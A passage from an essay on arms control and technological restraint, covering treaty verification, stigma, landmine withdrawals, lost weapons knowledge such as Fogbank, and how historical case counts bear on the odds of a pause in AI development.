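The theory covers bargains, so it explains little about a state that gives up a weapon alone, as the United States did with biological weapons. It explains why the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and why the Soviet Union was tempted to cheat, but not why governments signed a treaty they could not verify. Political uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman.

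### Telling the military version from the civilian one

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies are hardest to inspect for violations without exposing secrets. The study covers 24 technologies and 29 episodes, and looks at whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Rivals need closer inspections when a state could disguise a weapon as a civilian product, and those inspections expose more secrets when the technology is widely used.

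| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (long-range missiles from 1970) | Limits possible, with restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits possible, with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (drones, cyber weapons, space technology after 1970) |

Long-range military missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets between the 1960s and the 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but a rocket for launching satellites still looked much like one for launching warheads. By the 1970s the military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets stood on open launch pads, and the two countries agreed on limits.

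Military aircraft also became easier to tell from civilian ones. In 1932 a government could turn an airliner into a bomber. By 1990 nobody could mistake an airliner for a jet fighter, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited combat aircraft along with tanks and artillery. Baker counts the treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 that required verification. The treaty has since collapsed, mainly because of the quarrel between Russia and NATO, which was unrelated to telling aircraft apart.

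Chemical and biological weapons are harder for the theory to explain. Both have a small role in armies, and industry widely uses closely related technologies, yet governments accepted inspectors for chemical weapons and rejected them for biological ones. Quantity may account for the difference, since a useful stock of gas weighs many tonnes, whereas a laboratory can grow a stock of germs from a small sample.

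Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, such as microprocessors and electricity. Most would fall in the dead zone, and no agreement limits them. Including them would have made the theory look better than it deserved, because states had little reason to limit them anyway.

### What the armed forces wanted to fight with

Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* uses what each service had prepared to do to explain which of the three promises of 1939, on submarines, bombing and gas, were broken. The German submarine arm had trained to attack merchant convoys. The RAF had justified its independence by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland. Neither the German nor the British army had built its plans around gas. According to the summary on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, a force seizes on accidents that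 suit the kind of war it wants to fight. The RAF's raid on Berlin after stray bombs hit London fits this, while the mustard gas accident at Bari led to no escalation.

This explanation does better than one based on law. Dozens of states had accepted the submarine rule of 1936, while no detailed treaty on bombing was in force, yet restraint in submarine warfare broke down before restraint in bombing. It also does fairly well against an explanation based on advantage. In May 1940 Germany had the larger bomber force and Britain had more to lose from a bombing contest, yet the British cabinet authorised raids on the Ruhr. The submarine case is less useful for distinguishing these two explanations, because Britain depended on imports and Germany would have wanted to sink British merchant ships whatever the German navy preferred.

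*Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) gives several reasons besides fear of retaliation. Many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for use when the war began, conventional weapons were bringing victories, and raw materials ran short.

Military leaders' preferences matter less when civilians have time to overrule them. The American Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons, but Nixon gave them up. Swedish commanders asked for nuclear weapons for years and never got them.

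### Stigma

Price and Tannenwald attribute the non-use of gas and nuclear weapons to stigma. The test of this explanation is whether leaders hold back even when a weapon would help them and the enemy could not retaliate.

The best evidence that stigma restrained the use of nuclear weapons comes from people who disliked it. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They would hardly have complained about it if it had not restricted them. The public may feel the stigma less strongly. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran and found that nearly 60% would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

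Once a weapon is stigmatized, restraint is likely to continue, but it is hard to predict which weapons will become stigmatized. Nobody has given a convincing reason why death by gas is worse than death by shrapnel. Scharre and Lamberth think modern bans on gas and germ weapons get their force from ancient rules against poison, which is plausible but hard to test.

### Bullets and lasers

The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets, along with gas shells and bombs dropped from balloons. Expanding bullets have a soft or hollow tip that flattens inside the body and makes a larger wound. Britain, which made them at Dum Dum near Calcutta, opposed the ban and argued that ordinary bullets did not stop a charging "savage", but it joined in 1907. The United States never joined and has used expanding bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations. Most armies have kept to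 the ban for over a century.

Police forces and hunters every day use expanding bullets, which are banned in war. These bullets stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The stigma therefore applies only in war, which suggests it came more from that ban and the earlier ban on exploding bullets in 1868 than from the wounds.

No inspectors check for expanding bullets, and any ammunition factory could make them. A ban on producing them would have fallen in the dead zone. Governments banned only their use in war, which requires no factory inspections, and surgeons can often recognise the wounds. The theories about inspection apply mainly to limits on building or owning weapons. Armies also lose little by giving up these bullets, because ordinary rifle bullets disable soldiers well enough.

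States banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them widely. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale and the US Army was developing its own. That October governments adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The protocol allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, measure distance or guide bombs.

The ban on blinding lasers has held, even though lasers are common in armies and industry and the protocol has no inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth credit the ban's narrowness and note that a rule about what a weapon is meant to do can survive changes in technology. They also think a blinding laser would have had military value, but an army that can still dazzle its enemies gives up little of that value. The case is therefore good evidence that states can ban a weapon early, but not that they will ban one they badly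 want.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Rules agreed in 1980 required armies to mark minefields and keep mines away from civilians, but many armies did neither. Scharre and Lamberth cite an estimate that there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s, and these were killing thousands of civilians. Campaigners wanted a total ban, but in 1995 only 14 governments supported one, and every member of the negotiating forum had a veto. Canada moved the talks out of that forum, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. By 2022, the treaty's members had destroyed over 53 million mines.

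Many of the same groups then turned to cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground for years. In the Kosovo war the United States and Britain dropped about 380,000 of these small bombs, and a failure rate of 5% would have left nearly 20,000 unexploded. Ninety-four countries signed a ban in 2008.

Members of the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, but the treaties' definitions exclude some similar weapons. Members can keep anti-vehicle mines, and Australia made sure that it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bombs. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the stigma against the banned weapons had some effect on countries that stayed out. In 2014, for example, the United States promised not to use antipersonnel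 mines except in Korea.

Then Russia's neighbours began to leave.

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania said it needed every available means to deter Russia, which was using cluster munitions in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that the threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pointed out that Russia had never joined the mine treaty and used mines ruthlessly.

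Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

Scharre and Lamberth came closest to foreseeing this. They noted in 2022 that in 2014 Ukraine and Finland had raised the possibility of leaving the treaty, and they thought many countries had joined because they expected never to need mines. In their terms, mines had gained military value, and Russia had never reciprocated the restraint. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to maintain when one state's defection gives others a reason to follow. Russia was the main reason for the withdrawals, though the neighbours' joint announcement probably made Finland's decision easier.

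The theories about inspection did not predict the withdrawals, since no country left because another member was hiding mines. Legro's approach fits Finland, whose army had long planned to defend its border with mines and which did not join until 2012. Stigma did not keep these five countries in the treaty, but it may have helped keep Norway in. Norway also borders Russia, and its foreign minister argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. But Norway also had less use for mines, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340.

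### Seven weapons compared

The scores below are judgements about one limit for each weapon. For limits on building or owning a weapon, "retaliation" means that breaking the limit would lead a rival to build the weapon too.

| Weapon and limit | Military value | Fear of retaliation | Ease of checking | Holders | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: bombing cities, 1939–40 | High | High | Medium | Many | Medium | Failed within a year |
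| Battleships: building, 1922–36 | High | High | High | Five main navies | None | Held for 14 years |
| Gas: use in Europe, 1939–45 | Medium | High | High | Several | High | Held |
| Biological weapons: possession, from 1972 | Low to medium | Low | Low | Few | High | United States complied, Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons: use in war, since 1945 | Very high | High between holders, low otherwise | High | Nine | High | Held |
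| Blinding lasers: use, since 1995 | Low | Low | Medium | Few | Medium | Held |
| Landmines: possession, since 1997 | Medium, higher near Russia | Low | Low | Many | High | Mostly held, five members left |

No single factor predicts which weapons were restrained. Limits on battleships and on the use of nuclear weapons held even though both had high military value, while the Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons, which American officials thought were of little use on a battlefield. Stigma was not necessary for restraint either, since battleships carried none.

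Two conditions together explain restraint better than any single factor. States usually keep to a limit on a valuable weapon when they can detect violations by others and expect to suffer for their own. This fits the cases of battleships, gas in Europe, and nuclear weapons between the powers that have them. It also fits the Soviet decision to cheat on the ban on biological weapons.

The rule that weapons are restrained when both sides can see them being used and fear retaliation fails for bombing, where both conditions held. Requiring a clear line between permitted and forbidden use would account for bombing, because a bomb that misses a factory looks the same as one aimed at the houses next door. The rule also fails to explain restraint toward an enemy that cannot retaliate in kind, as when the United States used neither gas on Japan in 1945 nor nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Stigma or political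 consequences must explain those cases. Each added condition makes the rule fit more of the past, but seven cases are too few to test so many conditions, especially when the outcomes were known before anyone scored the cases.

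## Whether weapons persist after the race that produced them

The sceptic on LessWrong assumed that the world keeps whatever weapons it builds. Whether he was right can depend on what is being kept: knowledge, production capacity, stocks or use. Russian factories stopped making the T-54 tank decades ago, but Russia sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Any country with a large chemical industry could make mustard gas, yet the states that declared stocks of it have destroyed them all.

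### Does any technology die out?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, claims that technologies do not go extinct, meaning that somebody still makes new ones. In early 2011 he said on American public radio that he couldn't find a single invention that had disappeared completely. The journalist Robert Krulwich thought he could find one in half an hour, but KUNC's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011) reports that he failed. He tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Paleolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and people were still making all of them.

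Krulwich then asked listeners for help and chose three candidates: the corvus (a spiked bridge that Roman crews dropped onto enemy ships), the magnetic memory in early jukeboxes and computers, and radium suppositories. In *Technologies Don't Go Extinct*, Kelly says he answered with gangplanks, magnetic cores made for other purposes, and modern radioactive treatments for the rectum. Krulwich conceded, and Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011) also says Kelly proved him wrong.

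Kelly admits that the result may depend on semantics, and for the corvus it clearly does, because its surviving relative is a gangplank, which is not a weapon. If a harmless relative counts as survival, hardly any weapon can go extinct. In his book, Kelly makes the milder claim that a supposedly extinct technology "almost always" turns out to have a maker somewhere, which is probably true. But hobbyists who chip flint axes do not supply an army, so this is little evidence of whether a state could still field an old weapon.

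Greek fire is a better candidate than any of Krulwich's three. From the seventh century, Byzantine ships sprayed this burning liquid at their enemies. The empire kept the recipe so secret that it was eventually lost, and historians still argue about the ingredients. Kelly could fairly reply that armies later had flamethrowers, so the ability to spray fire came back even though the Byzantine method didn't.

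Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture covers only gaining capabilities. A stronger version would add that a civilisation keeps every important capability or can regain it. That extension is reasonable, since people who found something once can presumably find it again, and the second search is easier because they know there is something to find.

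Neither version has a deadline. Sandberg's example is a mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. A conjecture that allows 170 years for a calculator is compatible with almost any proposed AI pause. The conjecture also concerns what a civilisation could do, whereas the sceptic needed to show that states will keep the weapon.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

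*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes the common assumption that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is permanent, even if the weapons are not. It distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle.

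Explicit knowledge held in enough libraries will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge can die with the people who have it. If designing a bomb requires tacit knowledge, and everyone stopped designing and making bombs for perhaps two generations, later engineers would have to repeat something like the original process of invention, because the old drawings would not be enough.

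Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists expected that turning the nuclear material into a bomb would be the easy part. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, report that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

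MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs, some a million lines long, did not replace human judgement. In the mid-1990s the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie quotes an interviewee who remembered the three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. He said that people started to believe their calculations, and that the young believed them most once the older designers had left.

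The remaining evidence comes from other countries' programmes. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq bought a lot of equipment abroad and still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

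The Soviet case is weaker than it looks because the country was in ruins and had to produce its own plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The interviews are more persuasive about design, though weapons designers have an interest in believing they are irreplaceable.

MacKenzie concedes three points that limit the argument. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would know that it was possible, which the first builders did not. Civilian nuclear power and ordinary military engineering would have preserved some of the relevant skills. And a crude weapon might need much less skill than the ones states have chosen to build.

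An American experiment in the 1960s seems to be stronger evidence against them. The Livermore laboratory asked physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. They succeeded, at least on paper, but they never had to build anything, and experienced designers worked out for them how their tests would turn out. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy will not protect a design for long, but much weaker evidence about whether a country with no experienced people could build the weapon.

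MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, since it would only slow rearmament, though the delay might give other countries time to notice. Nobody has tested this over two generations, because no established nuclear power has stopped for that long. The argument also applies only to knowledge that people carry with them. It would offer little reassurance about a trained AI model, because anyone who has the weights can copy them as a file.

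### Relearning how to make a warhead material

In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The work required Fogbank, a classified material that the country had last made in quantity years earlier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA no longer knew how to make it. The NNSA had kept few records in the 1980s, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant survived.

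The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and arrived a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had faced the usual difficulties of starting a new plant, that retirements had made them worse, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The denial is hard to reconcile with the title of an article that Los Alamos's own journal published that year, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, cites the same article as evidence that the agency needed only to put in some effort.

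Bad management explains much of the delay. The NNSA had expected to relearn the process in two years, but the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Meanwhile the agency used the pilot plant less than planned because it spent the money on other warheads. The Government Accountability Office noted that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the plant.

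Fogbank therefore only partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The United States had made the material before and had good reason to want it again, but could not simply restart production. In an earlier review, the NNSA had warned its staff not to assume that "we did it before so we can do it again". Yet the country recovered within a few years, and the $22 million spent on fixing production was less than 1% of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected the whole programme to cost. The gap was also much shorter than two generations, and although the plant was gone, the laboratories and other factories were still running.

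Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, distinguishes between weak and strong declines of a technology. In a weak decline, people stop making or using the technology, but the materials, skills and institutions behind it remain, so they can restart fairly easily. In a strong decline, these have scattered or disappeared, and restarting is very hard. Fogbank was somewhere in between.

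The wider American weapons complex also lost some of its ability to make weapons in the 1990s, though nobody had decided to close it. According to Ritchie, senior officials lost interest after the Cold War, nuclear careers became less attractive, and expertise was lost, until the government became alarmed and acted to reverse the decline. Production capacity fell furthest. The United States stopped mass-producing plutonium cores for warheads in 1989. Los Alamos made about 30 in the years after 2007, and the next one for the stockpile was not ready until October 2024. The country still had thousands of usable warheads throughout that time.

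Much simpler weapons can also become hard to build again. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine many of its Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and then wanted more, but the Pentagon had not ordered new ones for nearly twenty years. The manufacturer, Raytheon, brought back retired employees in their seventies to show younger staff how to build them, and if the war had started twenty years later, there might have been nobody left who knew how.

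### Smallpox in two laboratories

Stocks of the smallpox virus have outlasted the disease. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since the 1980s only the United States and Russia have officially held the virus. The American samples are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the Russian ones are now at Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia.

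In 1996 governments agreed to destroy the last samples of the smallpox virus in June 1999, but they postponed this and have not kept to any later date. Supporters of keeping the virus want it for testing drugs and vaccines. They also worry that someone may have a hidden supply, which is reasonable because the Soviet Union had made smallpox into a weapon. Supporters of destruction reply that the existing vaccines do not contain the smallpox virus, and that an accident could bring back a disease that killed about 30% of the people who caught its most common form.

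The official count may also be wrong. In 2014 a worker clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. Even destroying every sample might not eliminate the virus permanently, because scientists have published its genetic sequence and have rebuilt a related virus from synthetic DNA.

Eradicating smallpox has made the remaining stock of the virus more dangerous. Most countries stopped routine vaccination by about 1980, so few people born since then have any protection. The defence against most weapons either declines along with the weapon or overcomes it. With smallpox, the defence has mostly lapsed while frozen stocks of the virus remain, so governments keep large reserves of vaccine.

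Smallpox has almost disappeared as a weapon. No state admits to having weapons that contain it, and no outsider has shown that any state still does. Two small collections are kept for research, far less than the tons that Soviet planners wanted.

### Old weapons still in use

Historians of technology often focus on when things were invented. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton looks instead at what people were using, and finds that they relied on much older technology than a history of inventions would suggest. He points out that the German army of the Second World War, though famous for its tanks, had more horses than the British army had in the First World War. It invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses and around 3,500 tanks, and at the start of 1945 it still had over a million horses.

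In the Second World War, the German army used horses mostly to pull guns and supply wagons. The British army had already replaced nearly all its horses with vehicles, but Germany was short of oil and trucks and was fighting a bigger war than its factories could supply. It gave the trucks and fuel it had to a minority of fast divisions, so the rest of the army moved at the speed of a horse.

Kelly treats Edgerton's book as support for his own view, but it supports that view only loosely, because Edgerton's evidence is about how much people use old things, not whether anyone still makes them. It also shows delay in abandoning old things more than it shows permanence. Within a few decades of 1945, the major armies had got rid of nearly all their working horses, although some people still know how to harness a horse to a gun.

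Ukrainian troops fighting Russia's invasion have used Maxim machine guns, a water-cooled design from the 1880s that the Soviet Union stopped making around 1945. A soldier near Bakhmut told the BBC in 2023 that his unit used its Maxim every week. The gun is too heavy to carry far, but it can fire for a long time without overheating, which makes it useful for defending a fixed position against a large attack.

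In March 2023 the Conflict Intelligence Team, which studies Russian forces using public photographs, published pictures of a train carrying T-54 and T-55 tanks out of storage in the Russian Far East. The Soviet Union had developed the T-54 just after the Second World War. These tanks would stand little chance against a modern one, but Russia was losing tanks faster than it could build them, and crews could use the old ones as artillery. Russia didn't have to build any of these because the Soviet army had stored them.

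The Maxim gun and the T-54 tank came back into use because large stocks had survived and newer weapons were scarce. If the Soviet Union had scrapped its stocks of both in 1970, nobody would have started making them again in 2023. Destroying the stock of a weapon that is merely out of date probably ends its use for good.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

People who hope that a society can abandon a powerful weapon often cite Japan. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth, popularized the example in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which he wrote with nuclear weapons in mind. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon copied them. By the end of the century, Perrin argued, Japan had more guns than any country in Europe. Then the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in the early 1600s, brought gunsmiths under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns, and warriors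 went back to the sword.

Perrin offered several reasons why Japan gave up guns. It had a large warrior class that despised a weapon any farmer could learn to fire. The sword had great symbolic and artistic value, and the gun was associated with foreigners. The islands were also hard to invade. If he was right, a country that led in a military technology gave it up for more than two centuries with nothing better to replace it.

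Historians of Japan have found much wrong with this account. In 1633 the Tokugawa government set how many guns its vassals had to bring to a war, and it did not tell them to give guns up. The vassals kept guns in their castles, and schools went on teaching gunnery. Tsukamoto Manabu, working from local records, showed in the 1980s that villagers also owned large numbers of guns, and official surveys in the late 1600s counted thousands in single domains. David Howell argued in 2009 that farmers treated guns mainly as tools for protecting their crops from wild boar and deer.

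The sword's return therefore needs less explaining than Perrin thought. After the government crushed the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for over two hundred years, so its armies had little reason to buy or improve guns, whatever they thought of swords. Perrin was right that production fell, that the state controlled it tightly and that Japanese guns changed little while European ones got better. But the shoguns had already beaten their rivals and wanted to keep them weak, so Japan is not an example of a state giving up a weapon that a rival still had.

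American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, and rival domains were soon buying modern rifles as fast as they could. Japan had not lost the ability to use guns, and it wanted them once it had enemies again. The case is decent evidence that a country at peace can leave a weapon mostly unused for a long time, but poor evidence that a country would give one up in the middle of an arms race.

### Weapons that were beaten and weapons that were given up

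The table leaves out hobbyists and museums. "Capacity" means the ability to produce the weapon in militarily useful amounts without first building a new industry.

| Weapon | Knowledge | Capacity | Stocks | Use in war | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Lost | None | None | None | Recipe lost, other weapons took over |
| Army horses | Survives | Low | Few | Rare | Beaten by motor vehicles |
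| Battleships | Survives | Very low | None in service | None | Beaten by aircraft and missiles |
| T-54 tanks | Survives | Low | Large | Ukraine | Outclassed, but kept in storage |
| Guns in Japan, 1640–1850 | Survived | Reduced | Large | Almost none | Left idle in peacetime |
| Deadly poison gas | Survives | Fairly high | Declared stocks destroyed | Rare | Given up by most states |
| Smallpox | Survives | Low | Two research collections | None | Disease eradicated, weapons disowned |
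| South Africa's nuclear bombs | Partly survives | Dismantled | None, but uranium kept | None | Given up |
| Nuclear weapons elsewhere | Survives, some skill lost | Reduced in the United States | About 12,200 warheads | None since 1945 | Kept in smaller numbers |

Knowledge persists most often, and Greek fire is the only clear case of its being lost. The other columns vary widely, so the claim that the world is stuck with every weapon it builds is false if it refers to stocks, factories or use.

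But most of the weapons that have disappeared offer no precedent for withdrawing a weapon that works, because something better replaced them, as happened to the battleship and the army horse. A weapon counts as given up only if its owners could have kept it, still saw some use for it, and had nothing better for the same job. South Africa's nuclear bombs fit this definition best, though the threat that had led the country to build them was fading. Poison gas fits it less well, because its largest owners had other weapons to rely on.

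Ritchie similarly distinguishes obsolescence from deliberate phase-out, and warns that no process can guarantee that a phase-out is permanent. A state determined to rebuild its nuclear weapons, regardless of time or cost, will probably succeed.

Once a better weapon has made an older one obsolete, nobody needs to check that states have given up the old one. If Britain had secretly kept a few wooden battleships in the 1870s, no rival would have cared. But a state that secretly keeps nerve gas after everyone else has destroyed theirs gains an advantage, as Syria's government evidently believed, so the chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague still have work to do now that the last declared stocks are gone.

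## What a count of historical cases can prove

The LessWrong sceptic counted 21 weapons that people had built and one, biological weapons, that they had held back, and offered 5% as a generous estimate of the chance of an AI slowdown. Such an estimate depends on its reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Someone else could just as honestly draw up a different list and get a very different answer.

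Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to turn a count into a probability. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it will occur in the next one at

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before we look at any cases, every underlying rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In effect it adds one imaginary case of each outcome, so an outcome that has never occurred still gets some probability. The sceptic had 1 restraint in 22 cases, which gives 2/24, or about 8%. If somebody finds nine more weapons that states held back, the count becomes 10 in 31 and the estimate rises to 11/33, or 33%, even though nothing about AI or the 21 weapons that were not restrained has changed.

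These numbers are only illustrative, and other ways of counting move them further.

| Way of counting | Restrained | Total | Chance of restraint next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's count, but biological weapons count as built | 0 | 22 | 4% |
| Sceptic's count | 1 | 22 | 8% |
| Similar weapons on his list merged | 1 | 12 | 14% |
| Nine restrained weapons added | 10 | 31 | 33% |
| Nuclear programmes only, one case per country | 22 | 31 | 70% |

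The rule also gives a range around each estimate. For 1 in 22, there is a 90% chance the true rate lies between about 2% and 19%, if the rule's assumptions hold. For 10 in 31, the range is about 21% to 47%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the choice of list can matter more than the uncertainty the rule measures.

### Missing cases and movable categories

Weapons that nobody built leave few traces, and some of them are still secret. Most people have heard of the tank, but few have heard of "death dust", radioactive material that an army would scatter over its enemy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered death dust and abandoned it, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty failed.

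This can distort a count badly. Suppose that states hold back 30 of every 100 useful weapons, and that historians remember all 70 of the others but only three of the 30. A careful reader would then find restraint in 3 of 73 cases, or 4%. The sceptic's list looks much like that, but it would look the same if the records were complete and states hardly ever held back, so we can't tell from the list whether restraint is rare or just poorly recorded.

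The categories are also arbitrary. The sceptic counted cannon, muskets, machine guns and artillery separately, though they are all guns, and he counted three kinds of missile. Merging similar weapons reduces his 20 named weapons to about 11. Splitting a category can change the answer even more. He lists nuclear weapons once, as a weapon that people built. But Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, cites 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Only nine states have the bomb now, so between 22 and 29 of these programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. Counted by country, restraint succeeded about 70% of the time.

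Both ways of counting are valid, but they suit different questions. A count by country helps to predict what a country in Sweden's position will do. A multilateral AI slowdown would need the leading powers to hold back together, so the relevant cases are joint decisions by rivals, such as the naval treaty of 1922 or the ban on biological weapons. There are rather few of these, and adding cases such as castles and muskets to the list does not increase their number.

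### Cases that influence one another

Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are independent and share the same unknown probability. But whether one weapon is fielded can depend on another. Armies built anti-aircraft missiles because other armies had aircraft, and a navy without aircraft would have had no reason to build a carrier. Restraint also spreads from one weapon to another, as when many of the campaigners who won the ban on landmines went straight on to campaign against cluster munitions.

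We can roughly correct for correlation between cases. If every pair in a list of n cases has a correlation of r, the list carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. With 22 cases and a modest correlation of 0.2, that is about four. Nobody knows the real correlation between, say, submarines and stealth aircraft, but counting the list as 22 independent cases clearly overstates the evidence.

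The same mistake can occur in forecasts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. A commenter thought the chance of a worldwide pause was practically zero. He listed ten powers that would all have to join, gave each a 20% chance, and multiplied, which gives about one in ten million. Someone pointed out that the ten would be reacting to much the same facts about AI. If they reacted identically, the chance would be 20%.

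The commenter had already conceded that the decisions were not independent. His better argument was that the reward for defecting grows as more countries pause, which would make the others less likely to pause. That is a claim about incentives, and multiplying ten numbers does not support it.

### Half a success

Anyone counting cases must also decide how to classify restraint that worked only for a while or only in part. The limits on building battleships, for example, lasted 14 years and could count as a success, a failure, or half of each.

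The post on an indefinite pause sorts moratoriums by whether governments or scientists soon lifted them. It counts the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous, as short-lived. It counts the bans on human cloning and the 1958 halt to nuclear testing as lasting, and says governments later wrote the testing halt into the 1963 treaty. But the Soviet Union broke the halt in 1961, and the United States soon resumed testing too. A strict coder would record the halt as a failure and the treaty as a separate, narrower success.

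Classifying ambiguous cases differently can change the success rate substantially. In Scharre and Lamberth's review of attempts to limit weapons, 11 of the 41 known outcomes were temporary or mixed. The success rate is 59% if those 11 count as failures and 85% if they count as successes. Both figures are far above any in the sceptic's count, largely because the review draws its cases from attempts at restraint, while his list draws them from weapons that armies adopted.

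Whether to count partial or temporary restraint as a success depends on how much failure the new case can tolerate. Halving the number of nuclear power plants removes roughly half of the waste, so partial restraint is useful there. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, as some people fear, the same degree of restraint would be nearly useless. A ten-year delay could still be useful to someone who wanted time for safety research.

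### How much anyone wanted it

Even a complete list with sensible categories would mix weapons that states badly wanted with weapons that hardly anyone wanted. Governments lost almost nothing by giving up the placement of weapons on the moon. Counting that case alongside the nuclear bomb or the battleship produces an average that describes neither kind of weapon.

The sceptic saw this problem when he argued that AI would be harder to give up than a tank. He may be right, but in that case his conclusion depends little on the count. He began with a frequency and adjusted it using a theory about why people give things up. That theory could be tested only on cases in which the technology's value varied and somebody had recorded it.

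### Two attempts to find the missing cases

Maas has tried to fill the gap with a list that has grown to about 160 candidates for technological restraint. Many are weapons, including several of the cancelled nuclear systems, but the list also covers many other kinds of technology. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Soviet officials cancelled a national computer network called OGAS.

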